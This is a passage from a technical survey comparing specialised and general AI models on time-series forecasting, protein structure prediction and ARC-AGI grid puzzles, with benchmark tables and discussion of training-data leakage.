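A different approach keeps the large-scale pretraining but replaces the text with time series. Amazon's Chronos converts values into a fixed set of symbols and learns to predict the next symbol, as a language model does with words. Google's TimesFM works on patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Sen and Zhou, 2024) described a first version trained on 100 billion measurements. TimesFM-3, announced in August 2026 (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*), has 330 million weights and learned from more than a trillion measurements, some of them synthetic. It can forecast several related series together. TiRex, a recurrent network, has only 35 million weights.

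These models forecast a new series from its history without further training. They are much more general than an ARIMA model fitted to one shop's sales, but much more specialised than a language model. A pretrained model for tables can also forecast time series. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, with no extra training on time series, beat the forecasting version of the company's previous model on fev-bench, a forecasting benchmark that includes outside variables.

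GIFT-Eval, the other main benchmark, has 97 tasks from seven fields and divides every score by that of seasonal naive. Its CRPS measure scores the whole range of outcomes a model predicts. *t0* (2026) reports that TimesFM-3 led the released pretrained models on CRPS in September 2026 with 0.456, less than half the error of seasonal naive. *Chronicle* (2026) reports 0.690 for a model trained on both text and time series, which rose to 0.754 after further training on examples that mixed the two.

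Small baselines do poorly on these benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides short GIFT-Eval forecasts into eight categories. TimesFM-3's error was 0.51 to 0.70 times that of seasonal naive, while the error of a straight line fitted to the history was 1.11 to 2.04 times that of seasonal naive. All the pretrained models also beat seasonal naive in every category of a reduced version of fev-bench.

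More weights do not reliably improve these models. On GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3 ranks above a version of Toto 2.0 with 2.5 billion weights. *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models via Multi-Patch Token Alignment* (2026) notes that two earlier families, Moirai and Time-MoE, stop improving or get worse as they grow, although its own model improves with size.

### When the test data are in the training data

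A pretrained model's training data may include the future values it is tested on, because developers take training data from the same public archives as the benchmarks. This cannot happen with an ARIMA model fitted only to the past of one series. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train any of them.

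Related series can leak information too. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on seven stock indices, not including the S&P 500, and some unrelated series. They then had it forecast the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. When the training data for the seven indices ran to the end of 2020 instead of stopping in 2019, the average error up to May fell from about 217 points to 190. The model had learned the shape of the crash from those indices, including the Dow Jones, which also tracks American shares.

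Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a smaller effect, if any, in Chronos, a released model. Its training files include data from some American rain gauges but not from others nearby. Chronos's loss was slightly higher on the gauges it had trained on, and after correcting for the gauges' difficulty, Yang and colleagues put any hidden advantage below about 6%. They also planted copies of series in training data. Chronos and TimesFM needed roughly 8 to 20 exposures before they forecast a copied series noticeably better, whereas Chronos's original training covered each day of the rain records only about once. Moirai showed no sign of memorising after 320 exposures.

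Rain at American gauges may not be typical, so the effect on other data could be larger. An advantage of 5% would be enough to change the order at the top of GIFT-Eval, where the t0-beta model would rank third with an error 4% above TimesFM-3's. An advantage that size could not explain TimesFM-3's lead over seasonal naive. The leaderboard labels models with known leakage, so users can leave them out.

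### Against models fitted to one series

Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They used four lengths of history for each process and forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and history length, and a classical method did in the other 20. AutoARIMA, which chooses the form of an ARIMA model automatically, was best in 10 of those 20.

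TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. The worst cases for Chronos-2, TiRex and two other pretrained models were about as bad as AutoARIMA's or worse, so pretraining alone does not explain TimesFM-3's reliability. Its advantage disappeared on forecasts more than 24 steps ahead, and it wrongly predicted a steep decline for one process that had levelled off.

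On data from a seasonal ARIMA process, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's when four or more yearly cycles were available. With only two cycles, AutoARIMA did not fit a seasonal pattern, and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than AutoARIMA's. But seasonal naive, which is given the length of the year and has no parameters to estimate, beat both. Welling's point that assumptions matter most when data are scarce therefore holds here for a fixed rule, but not for a model whose parameters must be estimated from the data.

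Ebrahim and El-Kotory also used 1,000 real monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. They tested each method with the full history and with only the last 24 months. The combination in the table averages the forecasts of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, another small statistical method. The times are for simulated series of 96 values. TimesFM-3 ran on a consumer GPU and the classical methods on one processor core.

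| Method | MASE, last 24 months | MASE, full history | Milliseconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.916 | not available |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.917 | not available |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.929 | 25 |
| Combination | 1.096 | 0.929 | not available |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 0.939 | 2,370 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.966 | 107 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.006 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 3 |

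With long histories, the pretrained models are barely ahead of the statistical ones, and four of the original competition entries still score better than all of them. Some of the pretrained models may also have been trained on M4 data. A later comparison used 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the differences among these three were not statistically significant.

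Pretrained models look better on GIFT-Eval partly because its headline scores compare them with seasonal naive, a baseline that AutoARIMA also beats easily on M4. GIFT-Eval also includes many series recorded hourly or more often, which Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not test.

TimesFM-3 runs faster than AutoARIMA, which is unusual for a general model compared with a specialised one. AutoARIMA is slow because it tries many candidate models for every series, whereas TimesFM-3 did that kind of work once, during pretraining. Even on an ordinary processor with 12 threads, TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds. A company with thousands of products could save a lot of computation by using it, but the licence for its weights forbids commercial use, a restriction Chronos-2 doesn't have.

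### Language models with context and tools

An electricity company may know that a heatwave is coming, which it could not learn from past figures alone. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models can use such information. They took 10,000 stretches of data that were difficult for leading forecasting models, and had AI agents write structured hints about what happened next. A hint might give the range of future values, or the start, end and size of a temporary rise.

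The scores below are MASE relative to seasonal naive. The forecasting models cannot read the hints.

| System | History only | History and hints |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.780 | not tested |
| Moirai-2 | 0.782 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.109 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.782 | 0.497 |

Without hints, both language models did worse than every forecasting model tested, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen data on which forecasting models struggle. Some of the gap arose because the language models didn't follow instructions. On medium-length forecasts, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values only 39% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2%, so Liu and colleagues had to cut or pad the rest. But on short forecasts, where the length was almost always right, GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse than TimesFM-3, scoring 0.851 against 0.750 (lower is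 better). OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, and Tan's results from 2024 don't show how those would do.

MoiraiAgent combines a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a specialised forecasting model, Moirai-2. GPT-5.6 Sol gets a first forecast of the right length from Moirai-2, then writes and runs code to adjust it to fit the hints, and checks the result. On short forecasts, MoiraiAgent's error was 5% lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol working alone with the same hints, and on long forecasts it was 23% lower. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) classes such arrangements as directing specialised computation rather than replacing it. The code can be crude, however, and in some cases it replaced natural fluctuations with flat stretches or straight lines, even as MoiraiAgent's average error fell.

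The agents that wrote the hints could see the true future values, so the scores with hints measure how well a system turns correct information into numbers. A real electricity company would rely on a weather forecast that might be wrong, and would have to work out for itself how a heatwave affects demand.

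## Protein structure: how much of AlphaFold's special design was needed

A language model trained on ordinary text added little to forecasting, but one trained on protein sequences has replaced a specialised part of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Developers have since removed other parts too, which gives some evidence about which parts the program needed.

A protein is a chain of amino acids (called residues once linked) that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The task is to predict the position of every atom from the order of the amino acids. Working out one structure in a laboratory takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that structures were known for around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known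 sequences. If Welling is right that human assumptions matter most when examples are scarce, those assumptions should help here.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind contest to predict newly solved protein structures before they are published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

### The specialised parts of AlphaFold 2

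AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins and lining up their sequences position by position. Related proteins usually keep the same shape even as their sequences change. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it. So positions that change together across the alignment are probably close together in the folded protein.

Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while having more than 100 helped little. Removing either of two large sequence databases from the search lowered the average score by less than one point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but not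 to refine it.

AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table, called the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of residues. The entries have to be consistent with one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The network builds in this piece of geometry through triangle updates, which revise the entry for two residues using their entries with every possible third residue. In simplified form, triangle multiplication is

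z_ij ← z_ij + Σ_k a_ik · b_jk

where z_ij is the entry for residues i and j, and a and b are learned transformations of the entries that link them to residue k. Triangle attention does a similar job but learns how much weight to give each third residue. Both are expensive, because doubling the length of the protein multiplies the number of triangles by eight. Networks with only one kind of update still produced accurate structures, but using both was better.

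A separate module turns the table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid body that can move and turn freely, even if this temporarily breaks the chain. Its central operation, invariant point attention, gives each residue a few points in space, and residues whose points lie close together influence each other more. Relying on distances makes the module equivariant and also builds in the assumption that nearby residues matter most.

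The last major ingredient is a training method that encodes no knowledge about proteins but improved accuracy considerably. Jumper and colleagues trained one network, had it predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, with three quarters of its examples drawn from these predictions and the rest from experiments. They made the second network's task harder, for instance by leaving out parts of the alignments.

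Jumper and colleagues also tested versions of the network with individual components removed. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the work, concludes that many mechanisms contribute and that their effects are largely additive. One piece of built-in physics, a final adjustment using a traditional formula for atomic forces, corrects impossible bond geometry but doesn't bring the overall shape closer to the experimental one.

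Removing a component from an otherwise unchanged network cannot show whether more data or a larger network would make up for the loss. Later systems provide better evidence.

### Replacing alignments and equivariance

ESMFold, released in 2022, needs no alignment because it gets its information about evolution from ESM-2, a three-billion-weight language model trained to predict hidden amino acids. According to *GeoEPred*, the ESM-2 models were trained on about 65 million unique protein sequences. To predict hidden amino acids well, a model has to learn which positions vary together, so its weights store some of the information that AlphaFold 2 looks up for each protein.

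The rest of ESMFold is specialised. Bau Lab's *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* describes 48 blocks that maintain a pair representation and apply triangle updates to it, followed by a module that produces coordinates. ESMFold's developers also trained it partly on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

AlphaFold 3, introduced in 2024, kept the alignments but gave them a smaller role. A module of only four layers transfers information from the alignment to the pair representation, and the network then discards the alignment (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*). Most of the remaining processing consists of triangle updates.

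The larger change in AlphaFold 3 was to produce coordinates with diffusion instead of the equivariant module. Diffusion starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a structure emerges. The new module is a transformer with no built-in rotational symmetry, and it learns from randomly rotated examples. The change also made the program more general. Invariant point attention relies on the fixed geometry of a protein's backbone, whereas AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

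### SimpleFold

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed much more of AlphaFold's special design. Its network has no alignments, pair representation, triangle updates or equivariant layers. Standard transformer blocks turn random atomic positions into a structure, using the amino-acid sequence as an image generator uses a text prompt.

The design still includes some knowledge of proteins. The sequence first passes through ESM-2, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies a typical local shape for each amino acid. The layers that handle individual atoms combine information only between atoms in nearby residues. Part of the training objective also rewards correct distances between neighbouring atoms.

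Wang and colleagues tested the main systems on 70 proteins from CASP14 and 183 from CAMEO22, an easier benchmark. The TM-score measures how well two overall shapes match, with 1 being a perfect match. The weight counts exclude the language model that ESMFold and SimpleFold share. The operation counts are for one pass through the network with a protein of 256 residues, and the times are for a full prediction with 1,024 residues on one H100 GPU.

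| System | Weights | TM-score, CASP14 | TM-score, CAMEO22 | Trillion operations per pass | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 million | 0.845 | 0.863 | 30.9 | 111.5 |
| ESMFold | 710 million | 0.701 | 0.853 | 3.4 | 43.6 |
| SimpleFold, smallest | 94 million | 0.611 | 0.803 | 0.07 | 14.0 |
| SimpleFold, largest | 2.9 billion | 0.720 | 0.837 | 1.4 | 111.4 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO22 but only 85% on CASP14. Most of the loss on CASP14 seems to come from working without alignments. ESMFold has triangle updates but no alignments, and it scores 0.144 below AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold has neither and scores slightly above ESMFold. The networks also differ in size, training data and objective, so this is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that for single proteins, scale can replace triangle updates more easily than a language model of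 this size can replace alignments.

An alignment is useful only if a protein has known relatives. On 77 "orphan" proteins with none, SimpleFold predicted local structure better than AlphaFold 2 and was about equal on the other measures. It also beat both AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold on 62 proteins that researchers had designed on computers.

Wang and colleagues emphasise SimpleFold's efficiency, but its operations per pass are misleading because it normally makes 500 passes to produce one structure. For a protein of 256 residues, the largest version uses about 690 trillion operations, while AlphaFold 2 makes four passes and uses about 124 trillion. AlphaFold 2 is also faster at this length, taking 8 seconds against SimpleFold's 37. The computation needed for AlphaFold 2's triangle updates rises steeply with length, so the times become equal at around 1,000 residues. With 200 passes instead of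 500, SimpleFold takes 45 seconds for a protein of that length. AlphaFold 2 also needs extra processor time to search the sequence databases.

SimpleFold has a clearer advantage with proteins that change shape. AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict one structure per sequence, while SimpleFold can generate many. When Wang and colleagues compared predictions with physical simulations of moving proteins, the correlation between predicted and simulated flexibility was 0.44 for SimpleFold and 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. But other researchers had retrained AlphaFold 2 to generate varied structures, partly on simulation data, and their version reached 0.48. SimpleFold reached 0.45 after similar training.

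### Whether triangle updates are still worth their cost

Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using Boltz-1, an open system modelled on AlphaFold 3. They trained three versions of its main network at each of three sizes, all with the same data and the same diffusion module. One version had the full set of triangle updates, one had triangle multiplication but no attention, and one was a transformer that updated only the sequence.

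Triangle attention turned out to be unnecessary. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues built a version without it, Pairmixer, which at the largest size matched the full network's accuracy with 34% less training time. For a complex with 2,048 residues or other units, it cut prediction time from about 1,000 seconds to 250.

The plain transformer was faster still, but it was less accurate than Pairmixer at every size given the same training time. Pairmixer predicted local distances better than the transformer in 93.7% of the test complexes. The difference was greatest for antibodies bound to their targets, where the contact between two molecules matters most. Pairmixer and the full network each placed the molecules acceptably in 23% of 70 cases, compared with 8% for the transformer. The transformer scored slightly higher on RNA, but that test had only 27 structures.

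These results are compatible with SimpleFold's. SimpleFold predicts single protein chains, uses a large pretrained language model and was trained on millions of structures. The transformer in Ouyang-Zhang's test was smaller, had no language model and had to predict how several molecules fit together. On that task, at that scale, triangle multiplication gives a large advantage for the same compute.

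*Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) tests TriHyena, a replacement that needs less computation. TriHyena still updates the pair representation, but it mixes information along the protein chain and doesn't use the entry for the third side of the triangle. In a small-scale version of RF3, another open system of the AlphaFold 3 type, it replaced triangle attention with no loss of accuracy. When it also replaced triangle multiplication, the lDDT score, which measures agreement in the distances between nearby atoms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.641 to 0.629 within proteins and from 0.290 to 0.251 where two proteins meet. The drop where proteins meet may have another cause, because the networks trained on pieces of at most 256 units and the test included much larger complexes.

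### Temporary scaffolding or a source of data

On one reading of this history, AlphaFold's specialised parts helped while data and compute were scarce, and developers could remove them later. Latent Space took this view when it titled its interview with Alex Rives, head of science at the research organisation Biohub, "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins". The introduction to Latent Space's *ESM* says that language models trained on protein sequences learned about structure without being shown any, and that this ability grows predictably with compute. AlphaFold 3's switch to diffusion and SimpleFold's steady improvement with size also fit this view.

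The other reading is that the specialised design was needed to produce the data on which simpler models now train. The largest SimpleFold learned from about nine million structures, fewer than 2% of them from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest. AlphaFold 2 used alignments to make its predictions, so SimpleFold benefits from them indirectly, even though it doesn't take them as input. The general network learned from its specialised predecessors, the reverse of what happened in chess.

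An experiment with a mid-sized SimpleFold gives the second reading some support. Wang and colleagues trained it on experimental structures alone and then on progressively larger sets that included predicted structures, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of data. But AlphaFold 2 also improved when it trained on predicted structures, so this doesn't show that a plain network depends on them more. A fairer test would train a plain network and one with triangle updates on the same experimental structures, with the same compute. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 reaches high accuracy when trained only on experimental structures, and they say its built-in geometry and physics make it learn from them "far more efficiently".

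The argument that AlphaFold's special design was temporary scaffolding is strongest for alignments. Protein language models replaced them without depending on AlphaFold, by learning from billions of sequences that biologists had collected for other reasons. The argument is weakest for triangle updates, because the best-known network without them was trained almost entirely on the output of networks that had them.

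For someone building a protein model today, the difference hardly matters, because hundreds of millions of predicted structures are already available. It matters much more in a field with only a few thousand expensive measurements and no equivalent of AlphaFold. There, someone would probably have to build a specialised model before a plain network could learn from its predictions.

### What the strongest systems of 2026 keep

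Biohub released ESMFold2 in May 2026. It uses a new language model, ESMC, which was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences and has six billion weights. The rest of the system adds only about 200 million more. According to *Biological Molecules as Language*, ESMFold2 refines a pair representation with the Pairmixer design and then places the atoms by diffusion. Users can supply an alignment but don't have to. Moradzadeh and colleagues list ESMFold2 among the systems that have removed triangle operations, but Tamarind Bio's *Use ESMFold2 Online* describes a main network built on triangle multiplication.

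The table gives results on FoldBench, a benchmark that covers several kinds of molecule. The last two columns show how often each system positioned two molecules acceptably relative to each other.

| System | Alignment | Single proteins (lDDT) | Antibody and target | Protein and DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold2 | no | 0.85 | 50% | 80% |
| ESMFold2 | yes | 0.89 | 53% | 79% |
| AlphaFold 3 | yes | 0.89 | 47% | 82% |
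| Chai-1 | no | 0.81 | not available | 71% |

Without alignments, ESMFold2 slightly outperforms AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. On single proteins, an alignment still raises its score from 0.85 to 0.89, so a database search can supply information that even a language model trained on billions of sequences hasn't learned. The two systems run at similar speeds. Tamarind Bio, which sells access to ESMFold2, reports that the model takes 15.8 seconds for 1,024 residues, about 1.3 times as fast as AlphaFold 3.

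The general language model that replaced alignments took more than 20 times as much compute to train as the whole AlphaFold 2 network, though it can serve many other purposes. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* gives 2.37 × 10^23 FLOPs for the language model alone. Jumper and colleagues trained the final AlphaFold 2 network for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which could have performed fewer than 10^22 operations in that time even at full speed. ESMFold2 also depends on AlphaFold 2 for data, since Biohub's *ESMFold2* lists the AlphaFold database as a training source alongside experimental structures.

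Other developers are putting extra compute into one of AlphaFold's most specialised parts, the pair representation, by enlarging it. *SeedFold* (2025) identifies its width, the number of values stored for each pair of residues, as the main limit on how much current models can learn. According to Moradzadeh and colleagues, AlphaFold 2 and 3 stored 128 values per pair. Protenix-v2, a 2026 system from ByteDance, stores 256, and RFD4-Proteina, a protein-design system from November 2026, stores 384.

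Some protein language models have added structural information back to their input. SaProt's vocabulary includes structure tokens, which describe the local shape of the backbone, alongside the amino acids. Foldseek, a program for comparing protein shapes, produces these tokens by translating a three-dimensional structure into a short alphabet. Rezaee cites SaProt as evidence that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". The tokens require a structure, and for most proteins the only one available is a prediction from a system such as AlphaFold 2.

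SaProt takes a structure as input, so it is weaker evidence about predicting structure. ESMFold2 is more relevant because its language model receives only sequences. The geometry comes afterwards, in the triangle multiplication. Biohub (2026) has published an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, which Scientific American reports were made with ESMFold2. Developers of plainer networks could also train on these structures.

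## Grid puzzles: very small recursive networks against large language models

The puzzles in this contest, like proteins with known structures, are scarce, so a network may have only about a thousand examples to learn from. In 2025, researchers reported that two networks, each with fewer than 30 million weights, had outscored several well-known language models on these puzzles. Any lead in accuracy was brief and partly due to an uneven comparison. Small networks still cost much less than language models on the easier puzzles.

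### The puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle has two or three example pairs of grids, and each grid has up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might show several blue outlines on black, and the second the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. Without being told the rule, the solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce its partner, with every cell correct. People's scores vary considerably, and according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

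ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but uses rules that combine several steps. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games.

Researchers also test these networks on Sudoku and mazes. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles, on which a good conventional solving program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a collection of recent handmade puzzles. In Maze-Hard, the task is to mark the shortest route through a 30 by 30 maze, which is always more than 110 steps long.

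### A working state and a proposed answer

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million weights. It has two modules, each a transformer with four layers. The low-level module updates its state twice, then the high-level module updates its state once. After two of these cycles, the network gives a complete answer. Training compares this answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and starts another round from the states the last round ended with. There can be 16 rounds, which makes the network as deep as one with 384 layers. Wang and colleagues modelled the two speeds on fast and slow rhythms in the brain.

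Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biology and one of the modules. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with two layers and about seven million weights. It keeps a proposed answer y and a working state z, which serves roughly as its notes. With x as the puzzle, a round goes as follows:

1. The network takes x, y and z and updates z. It does this six times.
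2. It takes y and z, without the puzzle, and updates y once.
3. It repeats both steps twice more, and training adjusts the weights using only the last repetition.
4. Training scores y against the correct answer and carries y and z into the next round, up to 16 times.

HRM's training traces errors back through only the last two of the six updates in a round, on the assumption that the states have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they usually hadn't. Tracing errors through all seven updates of the last repetition raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%. Combining y and z into one state lowered it to 71.9%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to a single state having to store both the answer and the reasoning. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later network built on the guess that y instead helps by giving the network access to earlier steps.

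TRM's accuracy on Sudoku fell to 79.5% in a larger version with four layers and half as many updates of z, which kept the compute about the same. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because HRM solved nearly all the Sudokus when they trained it on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000.

### The scores in 2025

For ARC-AGI, both networks learn from about 1,000 puzzles. The developers rotate, reflect and shift each puzzle and swap its colours to create up to 1,000 versions of it. At test time, the network solves altered versions of the test grid, and a program reverses the alterations and picks the most common answers. Most of the human knowledge lies in the choice of alterations, since someone had to decide that a puzzle's rule usually still holds after a rotation or a change of colours.

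This table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Jolicoeur-Martineau compiled most of the figures. The plain transformer was trained like HRM but answers in one pass.

| System | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | unknown | 0 | 0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown | not tested | not tested | 37.0 | 4.9 |
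| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | not tested | not tested | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Plain transformer | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The last row shows how narrow a successful design can be. This version uses fixed weights for how each cell influences every other, instead of computing them for each puzzle. That probably suits Sudoku because the same cells always constrain each other. The walls differ from maze to maze, and this version solved no mazes.

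Language models' scores of zero on Sudoku and mazes matter less than they seem to, because conventional programs already solve both. The program that measured the difficulty of Sudoku-Extreme can solve its puzzles, and a textbook search algorithm finds the shortest path through any maze. Anyone who needed the answers would use those programs or have a language model write one.

### Where HRM's score came from

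ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation considered the first result impressive for the network's size and the second no real progress. It judged the drop from about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 32% on the hidden ones to be at the high end of normal variation. Some variation was expected because the two sets had not been matched for difficulty.

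The drop matters more for the comparison with language models, because their scores in the table come from the official leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles, while HRM's and TRM's come from the public set. At 32%, HRM is behind both o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points, even though the transformer had not been tuned. HRM also used more compute than the transformer, which may explain some of the difference. HRM's hierarchy therefore contributed little to its score.

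Repeated refinement raised the score considerably. One extra round added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Training a network to correct poor answers evidently improves its first answer too.

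Augmentation was essential, but 300 versions of each puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

HRM normally trains on 960 puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the 400 puzzles in the public test. In the most revealing experiment, ARC Prize removed the other 560, and the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM was therefore learning mostly from the examples of the puzzles it had to solve. ARC Prize compares this to writing a program for each puzzle, except that the program is learned in training and stored in the network's weights.

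It is less certain how far these findings apply to TRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) point out that TRM's original results don't separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of extra test-time compute and built-in knowledge of the task. Vakde provides one hint in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, where a small conventional transformer trained on the same kind of data matched TRM's score on the public puzzles.

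### Two different questions

A language model receives a puzzle's examples in its query and has to find the rule by in-context learning. HRM and TRM instead train on each example as a separate item, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. When given a new grid, they receive only the grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so the rule for that code must already be stored in their weights.

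A language model can attempt a newly invented puzzle at once. HRM can't, because it has no code for the puzzle until someone adds the examples to the training data and trains it again. HRM's score therefore measures how well a network can learn a known list of puzzles from a few examples each, given hours of training, while the language model's score measures whether a system trained for other purposes can pick up a new rule on request. Boosted trees and TabPFN differ in the same way.

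Both approaches are legitimate. HRM never trains on the answers it has to produce, and a company with a fixed list of puzzles might not care whether its system can solve new ones. The language model may also have seen the format before, since the public puzzles have been online for years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), a summary of the foundation's findings, mentions evidence that commercial models have overfitted to the benchmark.

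Many systems fall between very small recursive networks and large language models. At one extreme, CompressARC has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize reports that it scores roughly 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. The winners of the 2024 and 2025 contests pretrained a network, then adapted it to each puzzle's examples. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) argues that a network trained from scratch on hundreds of versions of one puzzle faces a different task from a pretrained network adjusted on a dozen. Comparing their scores without accounting for their training budgets is therefore misleading.

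### How long the advantage lasted

HRM's accuracy advantage over the best general models lasted about a month at most. Wang and colleagues published HRM in June 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. By the time TRM appeared in October, Grok 4 was more than 20 points ahead of it on ARC-AGI-1 and had twice its score on ARC-AGI-2. Software built around Grok 4 had reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54%.

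ARC Prize's contest on the website Kaggle should favour small systems, because entries run without internet access on limited hardware. The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

At least one of the top entries uses a general language model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an open model with 176 billion weights, removed some of its parts and stored the remaining weights with much less precision so that it would fit on four modest GPUs. Several copies of the model write and test programs that turn the example inputs into the outputs, then pass the results to another copy for revision. This system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Building it still took specialised work, including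 further training on the system's own attempts, but most of that work concerns running a large model on little hardware.

Small networks have also improved. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. That is over four times TRM's score and close to what Claude Opus 4.5 scored a year earlier.

Networks like HRM are harder to apply to ARC-AGI-3. A player receives a 64 by 64 grid and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, so there are no question-and-answer pairs to train on. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score of a general model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July.

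The scores then rose quickly, partly because of the software through which the models play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led on ARC Prize's standard software with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same software and 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. Preserving reasoning requires little knowledge about a particular kind of puzzle, so these gains count mostly in favour of general models.

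### The cost of a solved puzzle

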